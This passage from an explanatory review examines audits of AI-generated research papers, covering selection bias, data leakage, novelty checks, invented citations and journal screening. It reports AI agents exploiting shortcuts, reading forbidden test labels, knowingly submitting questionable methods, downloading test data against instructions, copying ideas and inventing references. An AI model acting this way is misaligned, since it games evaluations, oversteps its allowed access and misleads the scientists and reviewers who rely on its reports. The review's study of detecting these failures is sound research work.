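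The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In two it reported only the shape-weighted score, which was the worse one. In the other 16 it reported neither but used others, such as the F1 score (explained below), the training loss or a measure of its own. This was partly due to the prompt, which asked for metrics "like" the two it named but also required results on the provided metrics.

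Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. None of 40 runs of The AI Scientist reported only the more flattering of the two measures, though a true rate of up to about 7% would still be compatible with that result. The 16 runs with other measures are harder to interpret, because the study doesn't show whether the replacements made the results look better. Training loss is a particularly poor substitute because it measures how well a program fits data it has already seen.

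### Swapping the test scores

A system avoids post-hoc selection bias if it ignores test scores when it chooses between experiments. Luo and colleagues tested for this bias by changing only the test scores.

The researchers took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each. Candidate 1 scored best on the training, validation and test data, candidate 2 scored second best on all three, and so on. They asked the part of the system that selects experiments to choose the best one. Then they reversed the test scores, so that candidate 1 had the worst and candidate 5 the best, and asked again. A system that ignored test scores would choose as before. They ran each version ten times per project, for a total of 200 choices per version.

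| Candidate chosen, ranked by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

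The AI Scientist never chose the worst candidate with the original scores, but chose it 49% of the time when that candidate had the best test score. Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the difference. Agent Laboratory was less sensitive to the change and still chose candidate 1 more often than any other.

The 200 choices come from only 20 projects, so they are not fully independent. The published significance tests treat them as if they were and therefore overstate the certainty, although the increase from 0% to 49% is so large that the conclusion hardly depends on those tests.

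The experiment also doesn't measure how much the bias inflates a typical paper's results. With thousands of validation and test rows, validation and test scores will rarely move in opposite directions as they did here. If five equally good candidates each score about 70% on 10,000 test rows, choosing the best on the test set adds about half a percentage point on average. The gain is about 1.7 points with 1,000 rows and more than five with 100. The bias is therefore most serious in papers with small test sets, many attempts and small claimed improvements.

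### What an auditor could find

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect the flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 cases from projects that the two systems had produced, half with the flaw and half without. The auditor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025. For each case, it received a description of the task and rules for detecting the flaw, and it answered yes or no. It also received the finished paper, and in one of the two conditions it received the logs and code as well.

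In the table below, a positive answer means the auditor said the paper contained the flaw. The true positive rate is the share of flawed cases that the auditor flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flagged.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | True positive rate, with logs and code | False positive rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
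| Inappropriate benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did essentially no better than guessing, which would score 50%. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74.0%. Luo and colleagues give a p-value below $10^{-7}$ for each of the four improvements, but the published percentages don't seem to support this. With 200 cases per condition, a standard test gives p-values of about 0.002 for benchmark choice and 0.001 for post-hoc selection. Both improvements are still significant after correcting for four comparisons.

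Some of the gap between the two conditions comes from how the cases were made. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If the text stayed the same, it contained no trace of the flaw, and no one reading only the paper could have done better than chance. A real leak would often have shown up in the paper as a suspiciously high score.

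Inappropriate benchmarks are a fairer test in this respect because the systems produced many examples themselves. The improvement here was smaller, from 57.5% to 72.5%, and the auditor still flagged 42% of the sound cases.

The auditor had an advantage over a conference reviewer because its prompt specified which flaw to look for and how. Its prompt for post-hoc selection may have been faulty. The version printed in the appendix has a detailed explanation of post-hoc selection, followed by a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. If the team used this wording, it might have lowered the score.

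The study did not include human auditors. An expert might notice things in the paper that Gemini missed, or might do worse than Gemini with thousands of lines of logs. The result shows what one inexpensive model could do with more material, and it is consistent with what the AI Scientist team found when they compared their own workshop papers with the code.

### What a flag would mean in practice

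Half of the cases in the experiment were flawed. If a particular flaw is less common among real submissions, more of the auditor's flags will be false alarms. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 AI-written papers and one in five has the flaw:

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 200 flawed papers | 94 | 157 |
| Flagged, of 800 sound papers | 354 | 240 |
| Share of flagged papers that are flawed | 21% | 39% |
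| Share of unflagged papers that are flawed | 19% | 7% |

When the auditor sees only the paper, a flag gives the conference almost no information, since 20% of all papers were flawed to begin with. When the auditor also has the logs and code, about 39% of flagged papers are flawed. That is too low a share to reject papers automatically, but the flags could help decide where experts should look. Experts would examine 397 papers instead of 1,000 and find 157 of the 200 flawed ones.

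Running all four checks makes false alarms more common. If errors on the checks were independent, a paper with none of the flaws would pass all four only 23% of the time ($0.58 \times 0.78 \times 0.71 \times 0.73$), so about three in four such papers would get at least one flag. The errors are probably not independent, since a confusing log could mislead the auditor on several checks, so the true share of these papers flagged may be lower.

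Some flags counted as false alarms may also contain real criticism. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes preregistered tests of an automated code auditor. In one test, the researchers examined 20 flags on code that counted as correct. When they ran the code on inputs taken from the auditor's objections, it disagreed with the reference solution in 2 cases and agreed in 9. The other 9 objections yielded no valid input. A further sample of flags, on scientific code, included real mismatches between code and instructions as well as contradictions within the instructions. A false positive rate therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone has checked the cases labelled correct.

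Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Their results support this if the logs are complete and have not been falsified. They acknowledge that their method may miss flaws that leave no trace in the logs. Sakana AI did not respond to a request for comment from Undark, which covered the study in January 2026.

### Tests with newer models

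Nobody appears to have repeated the noise or swap tests with 2026 models, but other experiments bear on the same questions. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that improved the score on a visible test set but failed on a hidden one. On average, two language models judged that the submitted solution exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of runs.

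One of the three tasks resembles the noise test. Its labels are coin flips unrelated to the data, so no honest method can reliably exceed 50%. The judges found exploitation in only 16.3% of these runs. But the agents frequently read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models, although the instructions forbade it. The judges did not count this as exploitation if the submitted solution was clean. Many of these runs would probably have failed the stricter standard of Luo and colleagues, who asked whether systems peek at all.

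The overall rate depends heavily on a more debatable task, in which several rows come from the same source, such as one user or device. Agents could predict a test row by averaging the known values for its source, but this fails in the hidden test because all its sources are new. The judges marked 82.5% of these runs as exploitation. However, the basic instructions didn't include the requirement that the method work for new sources, and predicting a known user's behaviour from that user's past is often sensible. A stronger finding is that explicit warnings against such shortcuts reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

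The transcripts often revealed the shortcut. Prasad and colleagues examined runs that both judges had marked, and found that six of the seven agents had shown awareness of the problem in at least 88% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the method's validity in 34.7% of its runs and submitted it anyway. An auditor with the full transcript could search for such remarks.

The Opus 4.8 papers on unpublished NeurIPS questions suggest the opposite. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them for negative ones, although 7 of the 11 collaborators they asked had expected the agents to select favourable results. A likely reason for the difference is that the agents in *BAITBENCH* had a score to improve, while those in the NeurIPS trial had a question to answer.

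The closest thing to a replication of the detection result comes from a Stanford team that built its own research system, *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026). The team took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, then did the same with claims from KOSMOS and a general coding agent. Auditors running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to find the altered claims. They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims an auditor finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The auditors scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full record and 0.268 with its report alone. With only the reports from the other two systems, they scored 0.135 and 0.315.

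So a much newer auditor also needed the record. But its task was easier than the one Luo and colleagues set. The record still contained the true version of each altered claim, so the auditor mostly had to find it and compare the two, whereas judging whether a benchmark is appropriate takes more than comparison.

The auditors did worse with the records of KOSMOS and the coding agent, and their misses show why access to the records isn't enough. One KOSMOS claim gave the share of the data with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary referred to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's report, Queen and colleagues had removed a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, which is the omission most like post-hoc selection bias. All three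 auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Queen and colleagues also tested people. Eight reviewers had up to an hour to find errors planted in a paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four received the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the full record and an AI audit agent they could question about it, and found an average of 3.50 each. With four people per group, the exact ratio means little, and the design can't separate the effect of the record from that of the agent. Still, only one of the 21 problems reported by the group with just the paper and code matched a planted error, which suggests that giving reviewers a large codebase and an hour to read it achieves very little.

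The audit agent also found a real leak. It traced some of DiscoveryAgent's stored predictions to a download of the protein benchmark's test data, which the system had been told to avoid. The team went back to the last checkpoint before the download, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. In the same comparison, KOSMOS had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet, and Queen and colleagues excluded its results.

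## Whether the ideas were new

A paper can describe its experiments honestly and still present an old idea as new. The AI system's code and logs are of limited help in detecting this, because the evidence is mostly in other people's papers. The system usually searches for such papers before starting work on an idea, and reviewers rely on what they have read or can quickly look up.

### How software judges novelty

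Automated novelty checks usually search a database for related papers, then use a language model to judge from the results whether the idea is new. A check catches an old idea only if the search finds the earlier paper and the model identifies the match. If, for example, the search finds the earlier paper 30% of the time and the model identifies 90% of the matches it is given, the check would catch 27% of old ideas, and a perfect model would raise this only to 30%.

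The search can easily miss a renamed method, because the model that named the idea typically also writes the queries. Label smoothing, for example, is a standard technique that trains a classifier on slightly softened labels. If a model reinvents it as "confidence tempering" and searches for that phrase, it may find only unrelated papers and classify the idea as new. The check can also fail when the method has not been renamed, as it did with e-fold cross-validation in the recommender trial.

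Some checks also calculate how similar the idea is to the papers found. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated research ideas, combines a score based on similarity with the model's own estimate:

$$s_{\text{final}} = 0.7\,s_{\text{similarity}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{model}}$$

An old idea in unfamiliar wording might score 8 out of 10 for being unlike the retrieved papers. Even if the model rated its novelty at only 3, the final score would be 6.5. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) criticises such similarity measures for comparing mostly surface features of the text.

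The prompt used in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) is better in this respect. It has the model search the web for the closest academic work and compare that work's central question, approach and contribution with those of the idea. But one of its conditions for a highly novel idea is that the search "reveals no close substitute", which can also happen when the idea isn't new but the search is poor.

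### Experts who looked for a source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that the idea in each document was borrowed and to look for its source. Experts in earlier studies had instead rated how novel AI-generated ideas seemed to them.

The researchers used 50 documents. Of these, 36 were new research proposals generated by an agent developed at Stanford University. The other 14 were examples published in earlier studies, four from the same agent and ten from version 1 of The AI Scientist. Most of the evidence therefore concerns proposals, and none of it concerns the workshop papers of 2025. For the new proposals, each of 12 experts chose the three out of five that were closest to their own field, and often spent more than an hour on a single proposal.

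The experts scored each document's similarity to existing work from 1 (completely new) to 5 (a method that corresponded one-to-one with earlier work). A 4 meant that the document borrowed significantly from earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the source papers to check the high scores. Afterward, 12 of the 50 documents (24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%) still had a 4 or 5. Including suspected but unconfirmed cases raises the share to 36%. Another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work, and two documents scored 1.

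None of the copied documents credited its source. The Stanford agent had explicit instructions not to copy or build on the papers it retrieved, but these did not prevent copying, just as instructions to other systems did not prevent them from inventing results.

The source authors often rated the similarity lower than the experts had. Gupta and Pruthi told their paper's reviewers that the score fell by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%. Experts who had been told to presume copying seem to have overrated the similarity. The cases the source authors upheld are more convincing, because researchers have an interest in claiming that someone used their work, and these researchers were willing to say when no one had.

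More experts per document would probably have found more sources, so Gupta and Pruthi call the 24% a lower bound. But other features of the study could have pushed the figure up. The first author had already examined ten of the published examples, given six of them a 4 or 5, and included them in the results after the source authors' corrections. Because these examples helped to prompt the study, they were not an independent test of the suspicion behind it.

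They also tested automatic detectors on 480 proposals, each of which GPT-4o had written by deliberately copying the idea of a single paper. The detectors included language models with and without a literature search, the search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin. None was accurate enough unless it was given the source paper. The main difficulty was finding that paper, so improving how detectors compare texts would not help much unless their search also improved.

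### Would human papers do any better?

Much human research is also incremental, and an expert given an hour and told to find a source will find one for some human papers too. Gupta and Pruthi's experts examined no human-written documents, so the study cannot show that AI systems borrow more than people do. One of the paper's ACL reviewers objected to the lack of a human comparison. Another suggested including proposals already known to be original, which would have shown how often the experts wrongly flagged original work. Gupta and Pruthi replied that two documents had scored 1, but that doesn't measure the error rate, because nobody knew beforehand which documents were original.

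In place of a human comparison group, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to search ordinary peer reviews of 990 papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017 for complaints about copying. The share of papers with a serious complaint ranged from 0.8% at ACL to 6.3% at ICLR, far below 24%.

This comparison is uneven because ordinary reviewers have a whole paper to assess and have not been told to presume plagiarism. If they noticed only about 30% of borrowed ideas, roughly the rate at which reviewers caught major errors in the *BMJ* trial, the true shares for human papers would run from about 3% to 21%, with the top of that range close to the figure for AI. However, nobody asked the source authors to confirm the complaints about human papers, and they might have rejected many.

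Gupta and Pruthi defend their instruction by comparing it to a search for bugs in software. People who expect bugs find more of them, and others can then confirm that the bugs are real. The analogy supports the individual cases better than it supports the comparison with human papers, because a programmer who wanted to know which of two programs had more bugs would have to search both equally hard. Gupta and Pruthi add that the findings would matter even if humans borrowed just as often, because language models make such papers much cheaper to produce, and conferences could receive many more of them.

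### Reusing an idea without its words

In January 2025, two researchers from India wrote to Byeongjun Park, an AI researcher at KAIST in South Korea, to say that a manuscript by The AI Scientist had used methods from one of his papers without credit. The manuscript proposed a new architecture for diffusion models, which many image generators use, while Park's paper was about training such models better. Park did not think the manuscript had copied his paper directly, but he was "surprised by how closely the core methodology resembled" his own. Ananya reported his account in a *Nature* feature, which Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?* quotes.

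Whether this is plagiarism depends partly on the definition. If plagiarism means presenting another person's idea as one's own, using different wording doesn't excuse it. If it also requires knowing about the source, the case is harder to judge. The model may have learned Park's method in training, found it in a search, or arrived at a similar method from ideas common to many papers. An investigator could check a log to see whether the search returned his paper, but the log wouldn't record what the model remembered from training.

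Similarity alone does not prove copying. Claude Opus 4.8's first ideas on the unpublished NeurIPS questions, for example, resembled the original authors' ideas. Specialists in a field often think of the same next step, and a model trained on their papers may too. Whether an idea was copied matters for deciding if anyone behaved badly, but much less for judging whether the paper contributes anything new, and Park is owed a citation either way.

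There is no settled standard for plagiarism in research. Gupta and Pruthi told a reviewer that they knew of no authoritative scale for measuring it. Northwestern University (2026) describes a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that considers several definitions for writing done with generative AI and holds the researchers who use it responsible for attribution. This is reasonable for someone who asks a model to help with a paragraph, but more demanding for someone who submits the output of an AI scientist system, because they have to search for the origins of an idea they did not come up with, in a field they may not know well.

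### What happened when people carried out the ideas

The Stanford team that built the idea-generating agent has run studies comparing its ideas with those of human researchers. In the first, expert reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel. In the second, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the team had researchers carry out the ideas. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models.

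Forty-three researchers each chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without knowing whether it came from a person or the agent. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. On average, they spent 103 hours implementing the idea and writing a four-page paper. Then 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code. Each project got four or five reviews.

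| Average score out of 10 | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, as proposals | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, carried out | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, as proposals | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, carried out | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four after execution. Scores dropped significantly more for AI ideas than for human ones on every measure, which is the study's main result. The evidence that human ideas ended up better is weaker. When the scores for each idea are averaged, none of the final differences is statistically significant. Most become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same paper are not independent.

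Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the drop. The executors of AI ideas spent fewer hours on average (94, against 113 for human ideas), but reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for following the original idea and for code quality. In six projects, all with AI ideas, the executor replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Leaving these projects out did not change the conclusion.

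Those six projects show how a proposal can earn credit for work that nobody has done. One AI idea called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer of the proposal thought could be a major contribution. The executor used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Another AI idea relied partly on a dataset that didn't exist.

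Si and colleagues found that reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work. Once there were results, reviewers checked whether it beat simpler methods, and also noticed missing comparisons and how much computing power the method needed. This makes the drop in effectiveness scores easy to understand, but the drop in novelty scores is odd because the core method had not changed. A working implementation may make it easier to see how little separates a method with an impressive name from a familiar one. The later reviewers could also count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, which might have made some ideas look older. That explanation is less likely, because it should have affected human ideas too, and they lost only 0.01 points.

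The scores of individual proposals also did little to predict how the same ideas scored after people carried them out. For novelty, the correlation was −0.02 among the 24 AI ideas and −0.08 among the 19 human ideas. With so few ideas, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 for the AI ideas or 0.46 for the human ideas to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. As a group, the AI ideas ranked above the human ideas when experts read only the proposals, but that advantage disappeared after people carried out the ideas.

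The study also gives some support to the point about incremental human research. The human ideas averaged 4.9 for novelty on a scale where 5 meant that an idea differed from existing work only in very incremental ways, not enough to justify a new paper by itself. After execution, AI and human ideas did not differ significantly in novelty. But these reviewers were not asked to presume that an idea had a hidden source, so both sets of ideas may include borrowed ones that nobody noticed. Gupta and Pruthi found such cases among examples that experts had already reviewed for novelty.

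### Newer models and newer tests

Both studies rely mainly on an agent from 2024, so their percentages may not hold for 2026 models. Better web search could help an agent find more sources, but better writing could make a borrowed method harder to recognise.

A lack of variety may also persist. Gupta and Pruthi compared titles and abstracts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with human ones on the same topics. The spread in meaning was 0.81 times the human spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.72 times for GPT-4o. If many laboratories run the same model on the same topic, they may get similar ideas, and an idea that was new when one laboratory started may no longer be new when another submits it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole distribution of generated ideas with the ideas in human papers.

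Other work from 2026 tests the software that judges novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* introduces a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas with expert judgements, and scores both a model's verdict and its written justification. The two need separate scores because, as *Think-Probe-Respond* reports, models' reasons are systematically inconsistent with their final verdicts. For example, a model might describe a nearly identical earlier paper and still call the idea new.

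Expert judgements are an imperfect standard for such tests. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) studies how unstable models' novelty verdicts are, using reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. One reviewer praised a paper as "the first work I have seen" to take a certain approach, which rightly limits the claim to what that reviewer had read. Software that agreed perfectly with such reviews would miss any sources the reviewers had missed.

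## What conferences and journals found when they checked

Gupta and Pruthi's experts could spend an hour looking for the source of a single idea, but conferences and journals have to check thousands of papers, mostly with volunteers. Their findings from 2025 and 2026 cover more papers than any of the audits described so far, but nobody knows how much AI contributed to many of those papers.

### A conference for AI authors

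Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required AI to do most of the research and writing. The organisers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, analysed the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). They received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) reviewed the other 253 and scored them from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 then went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

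The experts read only papers that the models had rated highly, so their opinions can't show how good a typical submission was or whether the models had rejected better ones.

The papers qualified as AI-written under the conference's rules, but people contributed a good deal to many of them. Authors estimated how much of the work AI did on the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. In 23.3% of submissions, AI did at least 95% of the work at all four stages. In 56.7%, it did more than half at every stage. In the other 43%, people did half or more of the work on at least one stage. Only 16.7% of the accepted papers used a specialised research agent, so the conference is better evidence about people working with general-purpose language models than about AI scientist systems.

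Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to have more human involvement, because the share of papers with almost no human work fell to 14.9% among accepted papers. The evidence for this is weak. Their percentages imply that the conference accepted about 7 of 59 such papers and 41 of the 194 others, and chance would produce a difference this large more than one time in ten. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage hardly changed among accepted papers (55.3%). Authors also had a reason to overstate AI's part, because the conference required AI involvement.

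One of the experts, an economics professor, found a study of simulated job markets "really interesting" and its results well supported. Other reviewers considered some of the work technically correct but uncreative. One expert read a paper on making generated text sound more human, which Gemini had called "technically flawless", and noticed that its analysis did not fully cover the three datasets. The expert suspected that the experiments were unfinished or the paper reported only the favourable ones, but could not tell which from the manuscript.

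One of the three prize-winning papers studied how San Francisco's lower towing fees affected low-income people. The economist Min Min Fong, who worked on it, said the AI kept using the wrong date for the change in fees, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. Studies of a policy usually compare the periods before and after it, so a wrong date puts some of the data in the wrong period. The result could still look plausible, and a reviewer would have to look up the date to catch the error.

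The organisers also ran software that searched the web for every reference. It flagged at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers, or 56%. Some of these flags may be mistakes, because the software flagged any reference it couldn't find. Bianchi and colleagues don't describe checking each flag by hand. If the search missed 2% of genuine references, a paper with 30 genuine references would have a 45% chance of getting at least one flag ($1 - 0.98^{30}$).

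Search failures probably don't explain all the unverified references, though. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, noticed that papers with fewer references had a smaller share verified. If the search missed genuine references at random, that share would be about the same for short and long lists. Some authors also reported that many of the references their models produced were invented or only loosely relevant.

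### A code audit with outdated knowledge

Agents4Science also published audits of the submitted code, linked from its *Paper Submissions* page, which could in principle find faults that weren't visible in the manuscripts. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that an accepted paper by the same team passed a code audit. The team's AI system first tested a way to detect attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. When the method failed, the system changed the question to why it failed. Code for the final analysis can be correct without showing that the question changed, so readers depend on the team to tell them.

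The audits could also be wrong. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rated submission 284 as high risk. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming software, wrote the report on 14 October 2025. One of its two "critical" objections was that the code called for four OpenAI models that did not exist: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. OpenAI had released all four by August 2025, and the conference was using GPT-5 as a reviewer.

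The report describes the models as missing "as of January 2025", nine months before the audit. Claude Code most likely relied on what its underlying model had learned in training and did not look up which models were available. Because of this mistake, it suggested that the experiments might have run on private infrastructure, cited the model names as a reason the code was unlikely to reproduce the results, and advised reviewers to ask whether the names were typos. It also counted the empty fields for access keys against the submission, although programmers normally remove such keys before sharing code.

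Some of the audit's other objections don't depend on this mistake. The submission contained no experimental results, only a link to an outside repository, and no script for calculating the percentages in the paper. But the audit report lists no files from that repository among those examined. The audit therefore shows that the submitted folder was incomplete, not that the results were wrong.

The report gives the file and line behind the false objection, so someone who knew OpenAI's models could dismiss it in a minute, but not if they saw only the "high risk" label. Agents4Science had no stage for authors to reply to reviews, so they could not formally correct such errors before the decision. Bianchi and colleagues do not discuss the code audits in their analysis or estimate how often the audits were right.

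### Invented citations at NeurIPS

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, it confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, puts the number of papers at 53. Either figure is about 1% of the papers scanned.

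GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told Goldman that about half of these papers were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. That estimate is less reliable than the citation count, because anyone can look up a citation, while AI-text detectors can mistake human writing for AI text. The scan doesn't show whether an AI scientist system produced any of the papers.

GPTZero's software looks for each cited work online and in academic databases, and flags it if the authors, title, venue or link don't match. An employee then checked every flag. This manual check was necessary even if the software is more than 99% accurate, as the company claims. If the average paper cited 50 works, the scan would have covered about 240,000 references, and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the genuine ones would create about 1,200 false alarms, many times the number of invented citations confirmed. GPTZero benefits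 commercially from finding many fakes, but it published examples that others can verify. The true number of invented citations could be higher, since employees checked only what the software had flagged.

The NeurIPS board pointed out to Goldman that an invented citation does not prove a paper's results are false. It suggested that some authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. One of GPTZero's examples fits this explanation. The paper *SimWorld* cites "John Doe and Jane Smith" for an article on web agents. An article with a matching title exists, but the names are made up and the identifier leads to a different article.

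Another paper had 15 invented citations, some with incomplete identifiers, which makes an isolated formatting error less likely, but its reference list can't show whether the experiments took place. How much an invented citation matters depends on what it supports. Comparing a method with a score from a source that doesn't exist is worthless, while removing one of ten citations from a sentence about earlier work changes little.

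NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations. They evidently missed some, but the share is unknown because nobody has reported how many papers they stopped for this reason. ICLR has since hired GPTZero to check submissions during review. This should remove many invented references, but it will also remove a visible sign of carelessness without improving the experiments.

Medical papers also contain invented citations. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes a Columbia University study of biomedical papers in the PubMed Central archive. About 4 in 10,000 papers contained an invented citation in 2023, compared with about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026.

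### Asking authors to explain their papers

Nihar Shah, who co-wrote Luo and colleagues' tests of AI scientist systems, is an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The journal judges papers mainly on whether the evidence supports their claims. In 2023 its editors desk-rejected about 6% of submissions, turning them away without sending them to reviewers. That share has since risen to about 53%.

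In August 2026 Shah picked ten papers awaiting desk rejection and invited their authors to a conversation. He described the results in "Asking Authors About Their Own Papers", a post on the journal's blog, which 机器之心 summarises.

| What happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| The author withdrew the paper | 1 |
| The author was too busy to talk | 1 |
| The author agreed to a meeting but did not attend | 1 |
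| The author answered every question | 1 |
| The author could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| The author could not answer basic questions | 3 |

The basic questions were about the problem, the notation and the claimed results. The three papers in the last row each had a single author. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third could not find where the paper supported several main claims in its abstract.

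TMLR rejected all ten papers. The author who answered every question had still made a serious error in one of the main conclusions, and acknowledged it. The journal allowed only this author to resubmit, after correcting the error or narrowing the claim.

Another author, explaining an analysis to Shah, unwittingly described p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Like post-hoc selection among an AI scientist system's experiments, p-hacking is hard to see in a paper that presents only the last analysis. Shah was able to identify it from the conversation, without code or logs.

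It is not known whether AI wrote any of the ten papers. After their meetings, two of the authors who had failed the basic questions emailed answers that the detection software Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated. That result applies only to the emails. Someone who can't explain a paper may have had a language model write it, or may have bought it or put their name on another person's work.

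The interviews can't show how common such authors are among TMLR's submissions. Shah chose the papers informally from those that editors already planned to reject, and three of the ten authors never spoke to him. Even if the seven he interviewed had been a random sample, three failures out of seven would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 82%. Shah also didn't interview anyone whose paper TMLR was sending to reviewers, and some of those authors might have struggled with technical details too. He did the interviews partly to check whether the journal was rejecting the right papers, and they made the editors more confident that it was.

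Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, even with a language model to help him understand them. At that pace, 1,000 papers would take 2,500 to 3,100 hours. He and three colleagues have proposed an automated exam called greCAPTCHA, which generates questions from a paper and the author's description of their own contribution. The author answers under supervision.

The team tested it on 31 researchers, who each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. When one score of each kind was picked at random, the score for the researcher's own paper was higher about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions did little to distinguish people's own papers from unfamiliar ones, because people could find the answers by searching the PDF. One participant had an AI system explain the unfamiliar paper from beginning to end, but scored 1.3 on it and 51 on their own.

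The exam is not accurate enough to decide who gets published. Even at best, it might misjudge one genuine author in five. At that rate, if 900 of 1,000 people taking it were genuine authors, it would wrongly fail 180 of them, more than the 100 people it was meant to catch. Participants also pointed out that an author may not know the parts a co-author wrote, and worried that the exam partly tests typing speed and English.

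### Two AI-written papers at IEEE Access

In October 2026 the journalist Benjamin Skuse reported in *IEEE Spectrum* on a trial he had arranged with the engineering journal *IEEE Access*. Its executive editor, Jenny Mahoney, agreed to screen two papers that were known to be AI-written. *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) gives a detailed account of his report.

Both papers were about optical solitons, which are waves of light that keep their shape as they travel. Skuse made one with the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and it described a study that nobody had carried out. He made the other with FARS, Analemma's AI scientist system, which proposed the research, ran computational experiments and wrote the manuscript. Neither paper reached peer review.

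The chatbot paper failed the journal's reference checks, in which one screening tool flagged 12 references as invented and another could not verify 24. These results gave Mahoney good reason to distrust the paper, although the tools do not test whether a study took place. Gaetano Assanto, a soliton researcher who had previously worked with Skuse, thought the paper looked professional but doubted some of its claims about physics.

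The FARS paper had no invented references. Mahoney said the journal would reject it because it relied heavily on preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. She also noticed that the figures had meaningless labels and other oddities that the tools had missed.

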